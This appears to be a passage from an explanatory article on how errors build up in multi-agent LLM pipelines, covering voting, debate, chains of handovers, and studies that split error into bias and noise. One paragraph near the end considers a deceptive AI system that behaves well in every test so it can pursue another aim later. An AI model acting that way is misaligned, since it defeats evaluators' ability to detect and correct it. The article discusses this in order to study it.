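The formula assumes that every step is equally hard. If agents were wrong more than half the time on even one of the million steps, the vote would probably fail there. The designers therefore tried to remove answers caused by confusion that was likely to recur. MAKER discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words) or in the wrong format, and asks again. Long answers often came from an agent that had made an early mistake and then argued in circles. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter answers.

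Long answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the overall error rate, but strict filtering reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent and equally likely at every step, both votes would have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the entire run. It happened much more often when the researchers accepted long answers and used software to repair faulty formatting.

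It didn't remove all of them. Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The correct move was to take disk 2 from the third peg and place it on disk 13 on the second. Some agents mistook the bottom disk of the third peg, number 14, for the top one, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. They disagreed about where disk 13 ended up in the stack, so their votes split between two candidates, because the system counted a move and its resulting position as one answer. The right answer eventually gained the lead it needed, and later samples extended that lead. If the misreading had been the most common answer, more voting would have confirmed it.

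MAKER's agents had almost nothing to interpret. The researchers put the strategy into every prompt: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and make the only other legal move in between. Each step had one correct answer, which anyone could check against the rules and the position of the disks. Meyerson and colleagues say this tests "execution" separately from "insight", and they leave insight to future work. In a preliminary experiment, they also had agents vote on how to break up multiplication problems. The system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers, but these problems also have only one right answer.

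Voting on each move could not have corrected an error in the strategy. The strategy in the prompt works for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, the same instructions would move the stack to the middle peg instead of the third, even if the agents followed them perfectly for two million moves and agreed unanimously on every one. In a delegation pipeline, the managing agent's brief plays the role of that strategy, and subagents that vote on how to carry out each step do not check whether the brief matches what the principal wanted.

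### Does debate add anything to voting?

Agents can also discuss a question before they vote. In a typical multi-agent debate, each agent answers alone, reads the others' answers and revises its own, for one or more rounds. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested whether the discussion improves on a vote over the first answers. The experiments used five copies of a model, seven sets of questions and three forms of debate, which differed in who could see whose answers.

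Voting without debate did best on average. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent was right 72% of the time, the best form of debate reached 74% and a plain vote 77%. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%. The difference was largest in arithmetic, where Qwen scored 81% alone and 99% with a vote, but 67% after five rounds of debate in which every agent saw all the answers. But debate beat voting by up to about two percentage points for Qwen on medical questions, and by slightly more on common-sense questions.

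Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how an agent might respond to its peers. The model treats an agent's belief as an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random, and every answer it hears from a peer adds a ball of that colour. If the urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, and five peers are each right 60% of the time, they add three right balls and two wrong ones on average. The urn then holds nine right balls out of fifteen, which is still 60%. Some debates move the agent towards the truth and others away from it, but its expected belief in the right answer stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Consistent with the model, the measured accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round.

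The urn model may also explain why debate can do worse than a plain vote. Discussion makes the agents' answers more alike without making the average agent more accurate, so it lowers the effective number of agents. Five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time have a correct majority 68% of the time. If debate made all five always agree but left each one right 60% of the time, the majority would also be right only 60% of the time.

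The proof doesn't cover every useful conversation, because the agents in its model only count answers. A real agent might read a peer's reasoning, find an error in it and have good grounds to change its mind. To measure how much such selective revision could help, Choi and colleagues used the correct answers to stop any agent from changing an answer once it was right. On formal logic, accuracy after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. A practical version, in which agents tended to keep or adopt the majority's answer, raised the average for Qwen to about 76% at best, just below the plain vote's average. It also gives the majority more influence on tasks where it is wrong. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, revision raised accuracy in mathematics considerably, but one peer helped almost as much as 29, which suggests that much of the gain came from having another chance to think.

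### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and colleagues proposed a voting rule that can overturn a mistaken majority. Each voter answers the question and also predicts how the others will vote. The winner is the "surprisingly popular" answer, which receives more votes than the voters predicted on average.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outnumbered. Suppose 60% would say yes if Philadelphia is not the capital and 90% would if it is. Voters who know these percentages, but not which situation is real, will predict a yes vote between the two. The actual yes vote is 60%, below the prediction, so "no" is surprisingly popular and wins.

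The proof that this rule finds the best answer assumes an unlimited number of ideal reasoners. Each must know how the votes would divide in every possible state of the world and hold some private evidence that is independent of the others' once the true state is fixed. Real people are not ideal reasoners, but the rule still made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge.

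Copies of one agent with the same brief don't have the private evidence that the rule requires. They disagree because of random choices, not because some have learned something the others missed. In the delivery example, 63% of the copies would say yes to a cut above 12% whether the principal wanted 10% or 14%. An answer could be surprisingly popular only by chance or because the copies predicted the vote badly, and neither would show what the principal wanted. The rule is more useful when agents hold different information, such as separate files or earlier conversations with the principal.

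Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, adapted the surprisingly popular rule to language models. They inferred the vote predictions from how often the models had agreed on other questions, rather than asking the models for them. In a simulation with two options and four agents, which were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the rule was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for majority voting. They also proved that when agents err independently and do no worse than guessing, the rule gives the right answer a smaller average lead than majority voting does.

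In one of their examples, two agents are always right and two guess at random. On one question, both guessers choose the wrong answer, leaving a two-two tie. The rule discounts the reliable agents' agreement because they have always agreed in the past, so it picks the guessers' wrong answer. Ai and colleagues therefore reversed the rule. Their version calculates the predictions that would follow if each agent had given a different answer, which in effect gives more weight to agents that usually agree with others. It breaks the tie correctly, and in the simulation it was right 90.5% of the time.

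This works because the basic theory assumes that agents agree only when they are drawn to the correct answer. Agents that agree because of a shared bias would gain the same extra weight. On real exam questions answered by four different models, the reversed rule raised accuracy only slightly over majority voting, from 89.3% to 90.0%. On a harder subset, where at least two models had chosen the same wrong option, the majority was right 17% of the time and the reversed rule 19%.

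## How do bias and noise build up along a chain of handovers?

In a chain of handovers, each agent's reading of its instruction becomes the next agent's instruction, so errors from different handovers combine. When agents only relay what they received, each adding a small distortion, bias builds up faster than noise, so a bias too small to notice at one handover can account for most of the error after many.

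### Adding up the errors

Suppose the instruction does contain a number, a 10% cut in delivery costs, and a series of agents passes it down from head office to the depots. Each agent rewrites the figure for the next one. A rewrite raises the figure by b percentage points on average and adds noise with variance s², unrelated to the noise of the other rewrites. After d handovers:

error = d·b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_d)

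The average error is d·b. The variances of unrelated noise terms add up to d·s², so:

mean squared error = d²b² + d·s²

Bias grows in proportion to the number of handovers. The standard deviation of the noise grows only with the square root of that number, because an upward error at one handover often offsets a downward error at another.

Suppose each handover adds a bias of 1 point and noise with a standard deviation of 6 points. After one handover, the squared bias is 1 and the noise variance is 36, so bias makes up less than 3% of the mean squared error. After ten handovers, the squared bias is 100 and the noise variance is 360, so bias makes up 22%. After 36 handovers both are 1,296, and in any longer chain bias makes up more than half of the mean squared error.

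If N agents with unrelated noise carry out every handover and pass on the average of their figures, the noise variance falls to 1/N of its size and the bias stays the same:

mean squared error = d²b² + d·s²/N

The two terms are equal at the crossover depth:

d = s²/(N·b²)

The crossover depth is 36 with single agents and 4 with groups of nine. Redundancy reduces the total error at every depth, for example from 160 to 32 at depth 4, but bias dominates the remaining error much sooner. The crossover depth is also sensitive to the size of the bias, b, because b is squared, so a bias of 2 points per handover would reduce the crossover for single agents from 36 to 9.

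The d² term depends on every handover being biased in the same direction, which is plausible when one model repeats the same kind of rewrite. If the handovers differed and their biases were unrelated, some of the biases would cancel, and the square of their sum would typically grow with d instead of d². But in any one pipeline, that sum would still be the same on every run, so rerunning the pipeline would not reduce it.

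*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models agents relaying a number and finds that mean squared error rises linearly with chain length, which matches the formula when b is zero. For yes-or-no messages, it assumes that each handover preserves a constant fraction of the message's advantage over a coin toss. If each handover preserved 90%, about 35% of the advantage would remain after ten handovers.

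### Where to put the redundancy

The effect of nine agents on a chain of ten handovers depends on where they work:

| Arrangement | Squared bias | Noise variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at each handover | 100 | 360 | 460 |
| Nine copies at the last handover only | 100 | 328 | 428 |
| One agent at the first handover, then nine separate chains | 100 | 72 | 172 |
| Nine agents at every handover, averaged each time | 100 | 40 | 140 |
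| Nine separate chains from the original instruction | 100 | 40 | 140 |

Nine copies at the last handover reduce that handover's noise variance from 36 to 4. They don't reduce the variance of 324 that built up earlier, because they all work from the same brief. If the brief is 15 points too high on this run, all nine copies start 15 points too high. A principal who watches many runs sees the managing agent's error as noise, but within a single run it is a bias shared by all nine subagents, and it stays the same however often they repeat their work from that brief.

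The correlation formula for averages gives the same result. The nine final readings share 324/360, or 90%, of their noise, so averaging them reduces noise only as much as averaging 1.1 agents with unrelated noise would. Judging by the spread of the readings, their average would be accurate to about 2 points, but its typical miss is 20.7 points.

Each handover that the nine chains share adds 32 to the mean squared error. Splitting the chains early therefore reduces error more than adding copies at the end. A principal who wants a second opinion gets more from giving the original instruction to a second managing agent than from asking the first one to use another subagent.

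The last two arrangements in the table have the same error and each use 90 agent runs, but they differ in practice. Averaging at every handover requires someone to merge nine briefs into one each time, which is easy for numbers but hard for paragraphs. Separate chains need no merging until the end. The principal also sees more of the noise with separate chains, because their final readings have a standard deviation of 19 points instead of 6.

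When agents vote, voting at every handover is more accurate than voting only on the final results of separate chains. Suppose each agent passes on the right meaning 90% of the time, and one misreading spoils everything after it. A single chain of ten agents then gives the right result 35% of the time. If all spoiled chains end in the same wrong result, a majority vote among nine separate chains is right only 17% of the time. With nine agents voting at every handover, the final result is right 99% of the time, because the group corrects most mistakes before they can spread. MAKER gained its accuracy this way, by voting on each move of the puzzle instead of on the finished solution.

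Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested pooling several agents' work at every step. Copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had to update a number, a letter and a level by fixed rules over 12 steps. In the chain arrangement, one agent performed each step and passed the result to the next agent. In the star arrangement, four agents proposed each update and a judge combined their proposals. In the mesh arrangement, four agents criticised one another's proposals and then voted. Agents started every step with an empty context, so an earlier error could reach them only through the message passed to them.

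Over 100 trials, the absolute errors of the 12 steps added up to an average of 2,094 in the chain, 1,241 in the mesh and 1,184 in the star. The chain's total was 1.7 to 1.8 times that of the mesh and the star, which Parks and Alharthi describe as roughly twice. Under their noise model, the factor would be exactly 2, because averaging four agents with unrelated noise halves the standard deviation.

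The experiment measured only the absolute size of the errors, so it can't distinguish a bias shared by all the copies from correlated noise, an imperfect judge or ordinary sampling variation. Any of these would reduce the factor below 2. Parks and Alharthi attribute the chain's drift to a small bias that each agent passes on, but their mathematical model contains only noise that averages to zero. Pooling copies would not have removed a bias that all the copies shared.

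### Agents that also read the original evidence

In the additive model, each agent knows only what its predecessor passed on. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* concludes that such a chain can only lose information, and that extra steps help only when they bring in new evidence, for example from a search or a check. In many pipelines, however, an agent can open the principal's original message or the files behind it. It then has to reconcile the reading it inherited with the one it would reach alone.

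A weighted average is a simple model of how it might do so. Let x_d be the figure after d handovers, y_d the figure that agent d would choose from the original evidence alone, and w the weight it gives to the inherited figure:

x_d = w·x_(d−1) + (1−w)·y_d

Suppose the agents' own readings all have the same bias B, and each has fresh noise with variance s². Subtracting the target from both sides and repeating the step d times gives:

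average error after d handovers = w^d × (initial error) + (1 − w^d) × B

Since w is less than 1, w^d shrinks towards zero. The initial error disappears, and the agents' own bias takes its place. In the delivery example, the target is 10% and the agents' own readings average 14%. With w = 2/3, the average figure changes as follows:

| Handovers | Chain starts at 30% | Chain starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
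| 0 | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 24.7% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 16.1% | 13.5% |
| 10 | 14.3% | 13.9% |

The left-hand chain corrects most of a bad mistake, while the right-hand chain starts with exactly what the principal wanted and drifts away from it. Both settle at 14%, so the same habit of checking the source that repairs an inherited error also gradually distorts a correct message when it conflicts with the agents' own reading.

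Each handover multiplies the existing noise variance by w² and adds (1−w)²·s², so the variance also settles, at s²·(1−w)/(1+w). For w = 2/3 that is s²/5, or 7.2. The four-point bias remains and contributes its square, 16, so the mean squared error settles at 16 + 7.2 = 23.2. The chain pools its agents' readings in sequence and ends up as accurate as an average of five agents who each read the instruction once.

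A larger w averages the noise over more agents, but it also makes an early mistake last longer. At w = 0.95, half of the initial error remains after 13 or 14 handovers. If every handover also added a rewriting bias of 1 point on top of the weighted average, the accumulated rewriting bias would level off at 1/(1−w) points, which is 3 points at w = 2/3, instead of growing without limit.

Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, measured how quickly an influence fades, using a weighting model from older theories of how groups of people form opinions. Chains of three agents judged whether 32 Taiwanese officials (31 legislators and a mayor) should lose their posts in the recall campaigns of 2025. Every agent saw the same evidence from Wikipedia articles and the officials' Facebook posts, but only the first agent also saw ten social media comments,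 most of them in favor of recall. Each agent passed on its stance, from −1 to +1, its confidence and a short reason.

The comments moved the first agent's stance by +0.171, compared with matching chains in which no agent saw them. The shift fell to +0.105 at the second agent and +0.078 at the third, a drop of 54% over two handovers. On average, about two-thirds of the shift remained after each handover. Comments against recall produced shifts of −0.066, −0.058 and −0.047, although the −0.066 shift was not statistically significant on its own.

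These figures record direction as well as amount, so they are good evidence that an inherited lean can fade. They don't measure error in the usual sense, because nobody can say which stance on a recall is correct. Even without the comments, the three models leaned against recall to different degrees, from −0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to −0.36 for GPT-4.1. In the weighted-average model, only leans like these remain once the comments' influence has gone.

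The handovers fit the model only roughly. When an inherited stance differed from what the receiving agent would have concluded from the evidence alone, the agent moved 24% of the way towards that conclusion on average. Corrections grew with the size of the disagreement, but less than proportionally. The average correction was 0.128 when the stances were one step apart on the seven-point scale and 0.222 when they were three or more steps apart. With a constant weight, the correction would have at least tripled. Hsu and colleagues add that three agents are enough to show a pull towards the evidence-only reading, but not to show that a chain would ever reach it.

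The weight later agents give a message also depends on what it contains. When agents passed on their stance and confidence without the reason, the later agents' average departure from their own readings fell from 0.097 to 0.021. So if a managing agent sends down conclusions without explanation, its subagents may mostly follow their own judgment. That helps if the manager is wrong, but does harm if only the manager knows what the principal wants.

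### When later agents exaggerate an early lean

Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, found that bias grew along a chain of agents rather than fading. They gave agents 70 scenarios about decisions such as visa approvals and organ transplants, and had them divide 100% of their preference among three people who differed in age, gender and race. In chains of four, each agent saw the original question and the reasoning of every agent before it. The preferences became more lopsided with each agent, and giving the agents different professions or roles did not stop the overall trend.

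Their main measure was the Gini coefficient, an index of inequality that is 0 when all three people receive equal shares and 1 when one person receives everything. It measures the amount of polarisation but not its direction, and it would also rise if an agent became more decisive for a good reason. A separate count of the final choices in one set of chains showed that the agents chose younger people, women and Black people more often. The prompts had told the agents to consider age, race and gender, which probably encouraged such choices.

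A weighted average can't produce this result, because it always falls between the inherited reading and the agent's own. The difference probably comes from how much evidence the agents could consult. Those judging recalls had a large body of evidence about each official, while those choosing between three similar strangers had almost none, so they could treat a predecessor's argument as a reason to lean further the same way.

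Li and colleagues added a single sentence to a visa scenario, crediting young people with many innovations. The first agent favored the youngest applicant and cited the sentence, and each later agent took the earlier reasoning as confirmation and favored that applicant more strongly. An inherited error therefore fades only if the original question, besides being available to later agents, gives them independent grounds for disagreeing with the message they received.

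### Chains in which only the last message survives

When no later agent can see the original, the agents' expectations pull a message in one direction. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out where such a chain ends. They studied how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. A learner hears some sentences, infers what language produced them, and produces sentences for the next learner.

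Their learners follow Bayes' rule. Each starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to the possible languages before hearing anything, and uses what it hears to update the prior into a posterior. If learners choose a language at random in proportion to the posterior, then after enough generations the chance that a learner speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability, regardless of what the first learner heard.

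This happens because learning by Bayes' rule passes the prior on unchanged. Suppose one learner's language already follows the prior, and the next learner uses Bayes' rule to infer a language from that learner's sentences. Averaged over all the sentences the second learner might hear, the resulting distribution over languages is again the prior. Under the conditions of the theorem, a chain that starts from any other distribution converges to the prior.

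For numbers that follow bell curves, the theorem leads back to the weighted average. Suppose an agent expects the figure to be near m, with variance v, and receives a message whose noise has variance u. Bayes' rule gives an average posterior figure of:

w × (message) + (1 − w) × m, where w = v/(v + u)

The agent's expectation m replaces its reading of the original evidence. A vaguer message has a larger u, so agents give it less weight and the chain reaches m in fewer handovers. Clearer messages slow the drift, but the chain still ends at m.

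When an instruction has only two possible readings, the long-run share of each depends on how often each one turns into the other. Suppose agents pass on an instruction about "the customer", which could mean the shop or the shopper. An agent that receives a brief about the shop writes one about the shopper 10% of the time, and an agent that receives one about the shopper writes one about the shop 2% of the time. In the long run, the share of briefs about the shop is 2/(2 + 10), or 17%. If the principal meant the shop, the brief is right 90% of the time after one handover, but 40% of the time after ten.

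The theorem holds under several conditions:

- All learners have the same prior and produce messages in the same way.
- Each learner sees only what the previous one produced.
- Learners sample from the posterior. If they always choose the most probable option instead, the result also depends on how much information each message carries. An agent with a 60–40 preference and an uninformative brief would then choose its favorite every time, not 60% of the time.
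- Every reading can eventually lead to every other, and the chain does not simply cycle between readings.

Delegation can easily break the last condition. Griffiths and Kalish use "sink" for a state that a chain enters and never leaves. The mistaken brief about Lord Huron's song is a likely example, because it was clear and later agents would have had no reason to suspect that the user had asked about a book. If a chain has several sinks, the starting point does matter, because it affects which one the chain enters.

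It is also uncertain how closely language models match these learners. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applies the theorem to models, running chains to discover what a model expects, but acknowledges that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines the sampling condition and proposes a way to tell whether a model's decisions are random or deterministic.

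In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran an experiment close to the theorem's setting. They wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners that made the same claims with different degrees of confidence, and sent each text through 100 separate chains of 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.0 Flash. Every agent saw only the previous message and had the same instruction, to share the important parts with the next AI agent.

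On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2. By the end, all ten had moved to about 4.4, and the range between them had shrunk by 87.5%. This experiment measured the direction of change, and hesitant texts became firmer while emphatic ones became milder. The result resembles what Griffiths and Kalish's theorem predicts, which is that every starting point leads to the same endpoint. The starting level still made a small difference after 100 agents, as the texts that started out assertive ended at 4.54 and the hesitant ones at 4.29.

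The pull towards 4.4 is largely a task-specific bias that raises some messages and lowers others. It recurred across 100 separate chains, so averaging their results would not have removed it.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tracked 26 details of a news article about library renovations, which measured only how much was lost. On average, 8.8 details survived 100 transmissions. Most of the losses came in the first 20, and the number then stayed nearly constant. The name of the city always survived, but half of the hedges were gone after one transmission. If the phrase "without hurting service" were lost in the same way, the last agent would receive a plain order to cut delivery costs. A count of lost details would include this as one missing phrase, even though its absence would push every reading towards a deeper cut.

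### Damage to documents over long workflows

Agents hand over finished work as well as instructions. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures how a document changes as a model edits it repeatedly. It covers 52 kinds of professional document, from accounting ledgers to sheet music. Every edit has an inverse. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order in a fresh session. A perfect editor would restore the original, so any difference between the original and the final document is damage.

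After ten such round trips, or 20 interactions, 19 models had lost an average of 50% of the documents' content. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost about 25%. GPT-5.4 preserved 71.5%, while GPT-4o, released 16 months earlier, preserved only 14.7%, so these percentages go out of date quickly. They still show how damage accumulates when no one returns to the original document.

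The damage builds up more slowly in later round trips. GPT-5.4 preserved 94.3% after the first. If every later round trip had preserved the same share of what was left, the final figure would have been 56%, but it was 71.5%. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions for four models, the damage continued to grow, though more slowly. The best of the four fell from 72.9% after 20 interactions to 58.7% after 100. The scores showed no sign of levelling off, unlike the number of surviving details in the news article.

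About 80% of the damage came from a small number of severe failures, each of which lowered the score by at least ten percentage points in one round trip. Between these failures, the models often restored documents almost perfectly. The additive model gives the right average for errors like these, but it doesn't describe a typical chain, which loses little until a severe failure occurs. Redundancy at each edit would help only if a rerun usually succeeded where the first attempt failed, which can't be determined from an average score.

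DELEGATE-52 measures only the amount of damage, by comparing each document with its original. It does not show whether a corrupted ledger tends to overstate or understate expenses. It also tests one model editing repeatedly, without a managing agent that writes briefs. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) also measured only the amount of distortion, in English texts that smaller models translated into another language and back 100 times. Factual accuracy fell gradually, and faster through Thai than through French. Limiting the randomness of the models' output reduced the distortion, so noise probably caused some of it.

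Measuring the size of errors but not their direction can make noise look like bias. In *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that call a series of tools. They found that total distortion grew in proportion to the number of calls, and proved that its deviations from the average grow only with the square root of that number, provided the influence of each step fades. This resembles the additive model's pattern of steady drift and slower-growing noise, but it doesn't establish bias, because they scored distortion at each call from 0 to 1. Scores that are never negative add up steadily even when the errors behind them point in random directions. Only signed errors, such as the shifts in stance in the recall study, can show whether the handovers tend to err in the same direction.

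Fan and colleagues recommend returning to reliable source data about every nine steps. In the weighted average, each return sets w to zero and discards whatever error has built up, but the agent that returns to the source still reads it with its own bias.

### How deep real chains are

Most delegation today is shallow. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) analysed 7,244 sessions in which the coding agents Claude Code and Codex used at least one tool. The agent created a subagent in 563 of them, or 7.8%. It created exactly one in 74.5% of those sessions, and no subagent created another. A typical chain with a subagent therefore has two handovers, from the user to the main agent and from the main agent to the subagent.

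The use of subagents varies a great deal between models and tasks. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents large review jobs, such as a security audit of 100 files, with prompts that neither required nor prohibited subagents. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable in 44, but Claude Opus 5 and the Codex and Gemini command-line agents never did. In the long coding tasks of *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), Claude Code had several subagents working at once for 52.7% of the median run, compared with 23.9% for Codex and 15.6% for Kimi Code.

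At a depth of two, the additive model with a bias of 1 point and a noise standard deviation of 6 gives a mean squared error of 4 + 72 = 76. Almost all of this is noise, so redundancy can remove much of it. Nine subagents working from one brief would reduce the error to 44, and nine separate chains from the user's own instruction would reduce it to 12. Bias would contribute as much error as noise only if each handover added about 4.2 points of bias. That is a lot for a single handover, but only slightly more than the four points by which agents misread the original delivery instruction.

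Using 1,012 records of multi-agent systems working on benchmarks, and allowing for differences between the systems, he also estimates that about one brief in sixteen sends the next agent off target. If such failures were independent, a chain of ten briefs would have a 47% chance of at least one. The estimate rests mainly on one system, and it is probably too high because a run that is already failing tends to produce extra handovers. It also doesn't measure whether repeated attempts would go wrong in the same way.

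A team can add agents without lengthening its chain of handovers. The team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had 999 helpers, but if they delegated nothing further, there were only two handovers, from the principal to the lead and from the lead to each helper. In such a team, every helper depends on the same lead, so without an outside check such as the team's grader, a misreading by the lead could reach all 999 briefs.

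## Are the errors of language models mostly bias or mostly noise?

The more an agent's error varies from run to run, the more a pipeline gains from extra copies of that agent. Two studies from 2026 measured this variation and seem to disagree. Hägele and colleagues found that noise makes up a growing share of models' errors as the models reason for longer, which would make redundancy more useful. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found that about 90% of the variance in models' errors on estimation problems was shared across all answers to the same question, so redundancy would remove very little of it.

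### Noise grows with longer reasoning

In 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities tend to be a "hot mess" whose behavior fits no single goal. Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, built on that idea. They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, in which an agent tries to fix a reported software bug and automatic tests check the result.

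When results are simply right or wrong, the noise share of the error has a concrete meaning. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, with a target of 1. If an agent is right with probability p on a question, its average score is p, and:

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

mean squared error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

On a single yes-or-no question, dividing the variance by the mean squared error gives p, the agent's chance of being right. Noise is therefore more than half of the error exactly when the agent is right more than half the time, which is also when a majority vote helps. Over a whole set of questions, the noise share is the chance that a second attempt succeeds where the first one failed. This overall share can hide the questions on which voting hurts. The agent that was right 90% of the time on 60% of its tasks and 40% of the time on the rest has a noise share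 of 50%, yet a majority vote over many attempts lowers its accuracy from 70% to 60%.

On multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues found similar patterns with squared error and with their probability-based measure. They sorted questions by how long a model reasoned or how many actions it took. In every setting, noise's share of the error rose with longer reasoning or more actions.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone might explain this trend. To account for this, the team also split each question's answers at their median length. The longer answers had a much higher noise share than the shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate. This is better evidence because it compares answers to the same question, but it doesn't prove that length causes noise. A run that has already gone wrong may also go on for longer, as often happened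 with MAKER's long answers.

The results on model size were mixed. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters (a network's adjustable numbers), noise made up a smaller share of the larger models' error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, noise's share stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was unsteady. The team also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than noise, so noise made up a larger share of the remaining error.

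Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, which lets it reason for longer, improved accuracy and slightly reduced the noise share in every model except Sonnet 4. This is consistent with the main trend, because a larger budget may give a model room to find and correct its slips, while an unusually long answer under a fixed budget may be a sign of trouble. The effect of unusually long answers was much stronger than the effect of a larger budget.

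The team also directly tested redundancy, known in machine learning as ensembling. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged the probabilities it gave to the options, in groups of up to 32 answers. The noise variance was inversely proportional to group size and the bias stayed the same, as expected from the formula for averages when the noise in different answers is unrelated.

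Hägele and colleagues add that ensembling may be impractical where actions are irreversible. Nine agents can each propose a cut in delivery costs, and a manager can average the proposals before anyone acts, but if one agent cancels a courier contract, averaging can't undo it. A pipeline therefore has to pool decisions before it carries them out, as MAKER did with every move of its puzzle. Pooling is hardest in long sequences of real actions, where noise made up the largest share of error and pooling would help most.

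### What the noise share leaves out

Critics of the study objected that the share of error due to noise doesn't show how large the bias or the noise is. Noise makes up 69% of the error in the delivery example. An agent with the same bias but a noise variance of 4 instead of 36 would have a noise share of only 20%, even though it would be more accurate. With enough copies, both agents would miss by the same four points. To know how much error redundancy will leave, a principal needs the size of the bias, which can be large even when the noise share is high.

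Sohl-Dickstein agreed that the share describes the composition of errors, not their frequency, and the team revised its summary of the work to make this clear. But he argued that composition also matters. A model whose errors are mostly noise might work towards an unintended outcome in one run, but its copies would not all work towards the same outcome, and it would not keep pursuing it over time.

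A deceptive AI system that behaved well during every test so that it could pursue another aim later would show little bias in the results. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a system fits the definition of bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody intended. He is right about the definition, but an experiment can count only the errors that occur while it runs, so a low measured bias is weak evidence against this kind of deception.

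The critics also thought the paper overstated its results on size, because the noise share stayed level or fell with size in most of the comparisons between language models. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that the share rose in two of the three kinds of evidence: the experiment with small networks and a survey in which people ranked animals, organizations and AI models by intelligence and by consistency. Neither is much of a guide to delegated office work. The finding about length rests on far more evidence, and the critics mostly did not dispute it.

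### Estimation problems, where most of the error repeats

A Fermi problem asks for a quantity that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the participants at a conference drank. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave 529 of these problems to 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They collected 2.51 million answers, about 350 from each model to each question, before any agent saw another's answer. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of +1 and one a hundred times too low has an error of −2. A team's answer was the average of its agents' answers on this scale.

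They then split the errors into overall bias, task-specific bias and noise. In the median model, task-specific bias accounted for 90.6% of the variance and noise for 9.4%. Overall bias adds to the mean squared error but not to the variance, so noise was at most 9.4% of that model's mean squared error.

Teams of thirty copies reduced a single agent's error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at best. Fortuna and Bertalanič estimated how much an unbiased team would have gained by keeping the size of every error but giving it a random sign, so that a model's errors on a question no longer tended to go in the same direction. Teams of thirty would then have reduced the error by 74 to 79%.

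Noise did not cause the difference. After the researchers subtracted the average error for each question and run, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between teammates, with correlations from −0.010 to +0.032. The teams did about as well as thirty independent draws from the same model could.

The formula for averages predicts that thirty agents with these shares of bias and noise would reduce the mean squared error by about 9%. The reported gain is smaller because the main measure was the absolute error, with any miss above five orders of magnitude counted as five. Suppose two answers are too high by 2 and by 4 orders of magnitude. Their mean absolute error is 3, and their average is also too high by 3, so averaging leaves the absolute error unchanged, although it lowers the mean squared error from 10 to 9. Averaging reduces the absolute error only on questions where some answers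 are too high and others too low, which rarely happens when the bias is much larger than the noise.

Part of the bias was that every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, typically switching at about two million. But this pattern explained only 17% of the variance of the task-specific bias in the median model. Mistakes in the answer key don't explain much of the rest. An audit marked 5.5% of the questions as possibly mislabelled, and leaving them out changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%.

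The result held on 500 questions from Science Olympiad, a school competition, where teams of thirty gained a median of 1.0%. A third set had only 15 questions on the number of objects in a container. Noise made up 24% of the variance there, and the median gain was only 2.1%, but the error of one model, gpt-oss-20b, fell by 21.7%. Small models can therefore benefit from averaging when their answers scatter widely around the truth.

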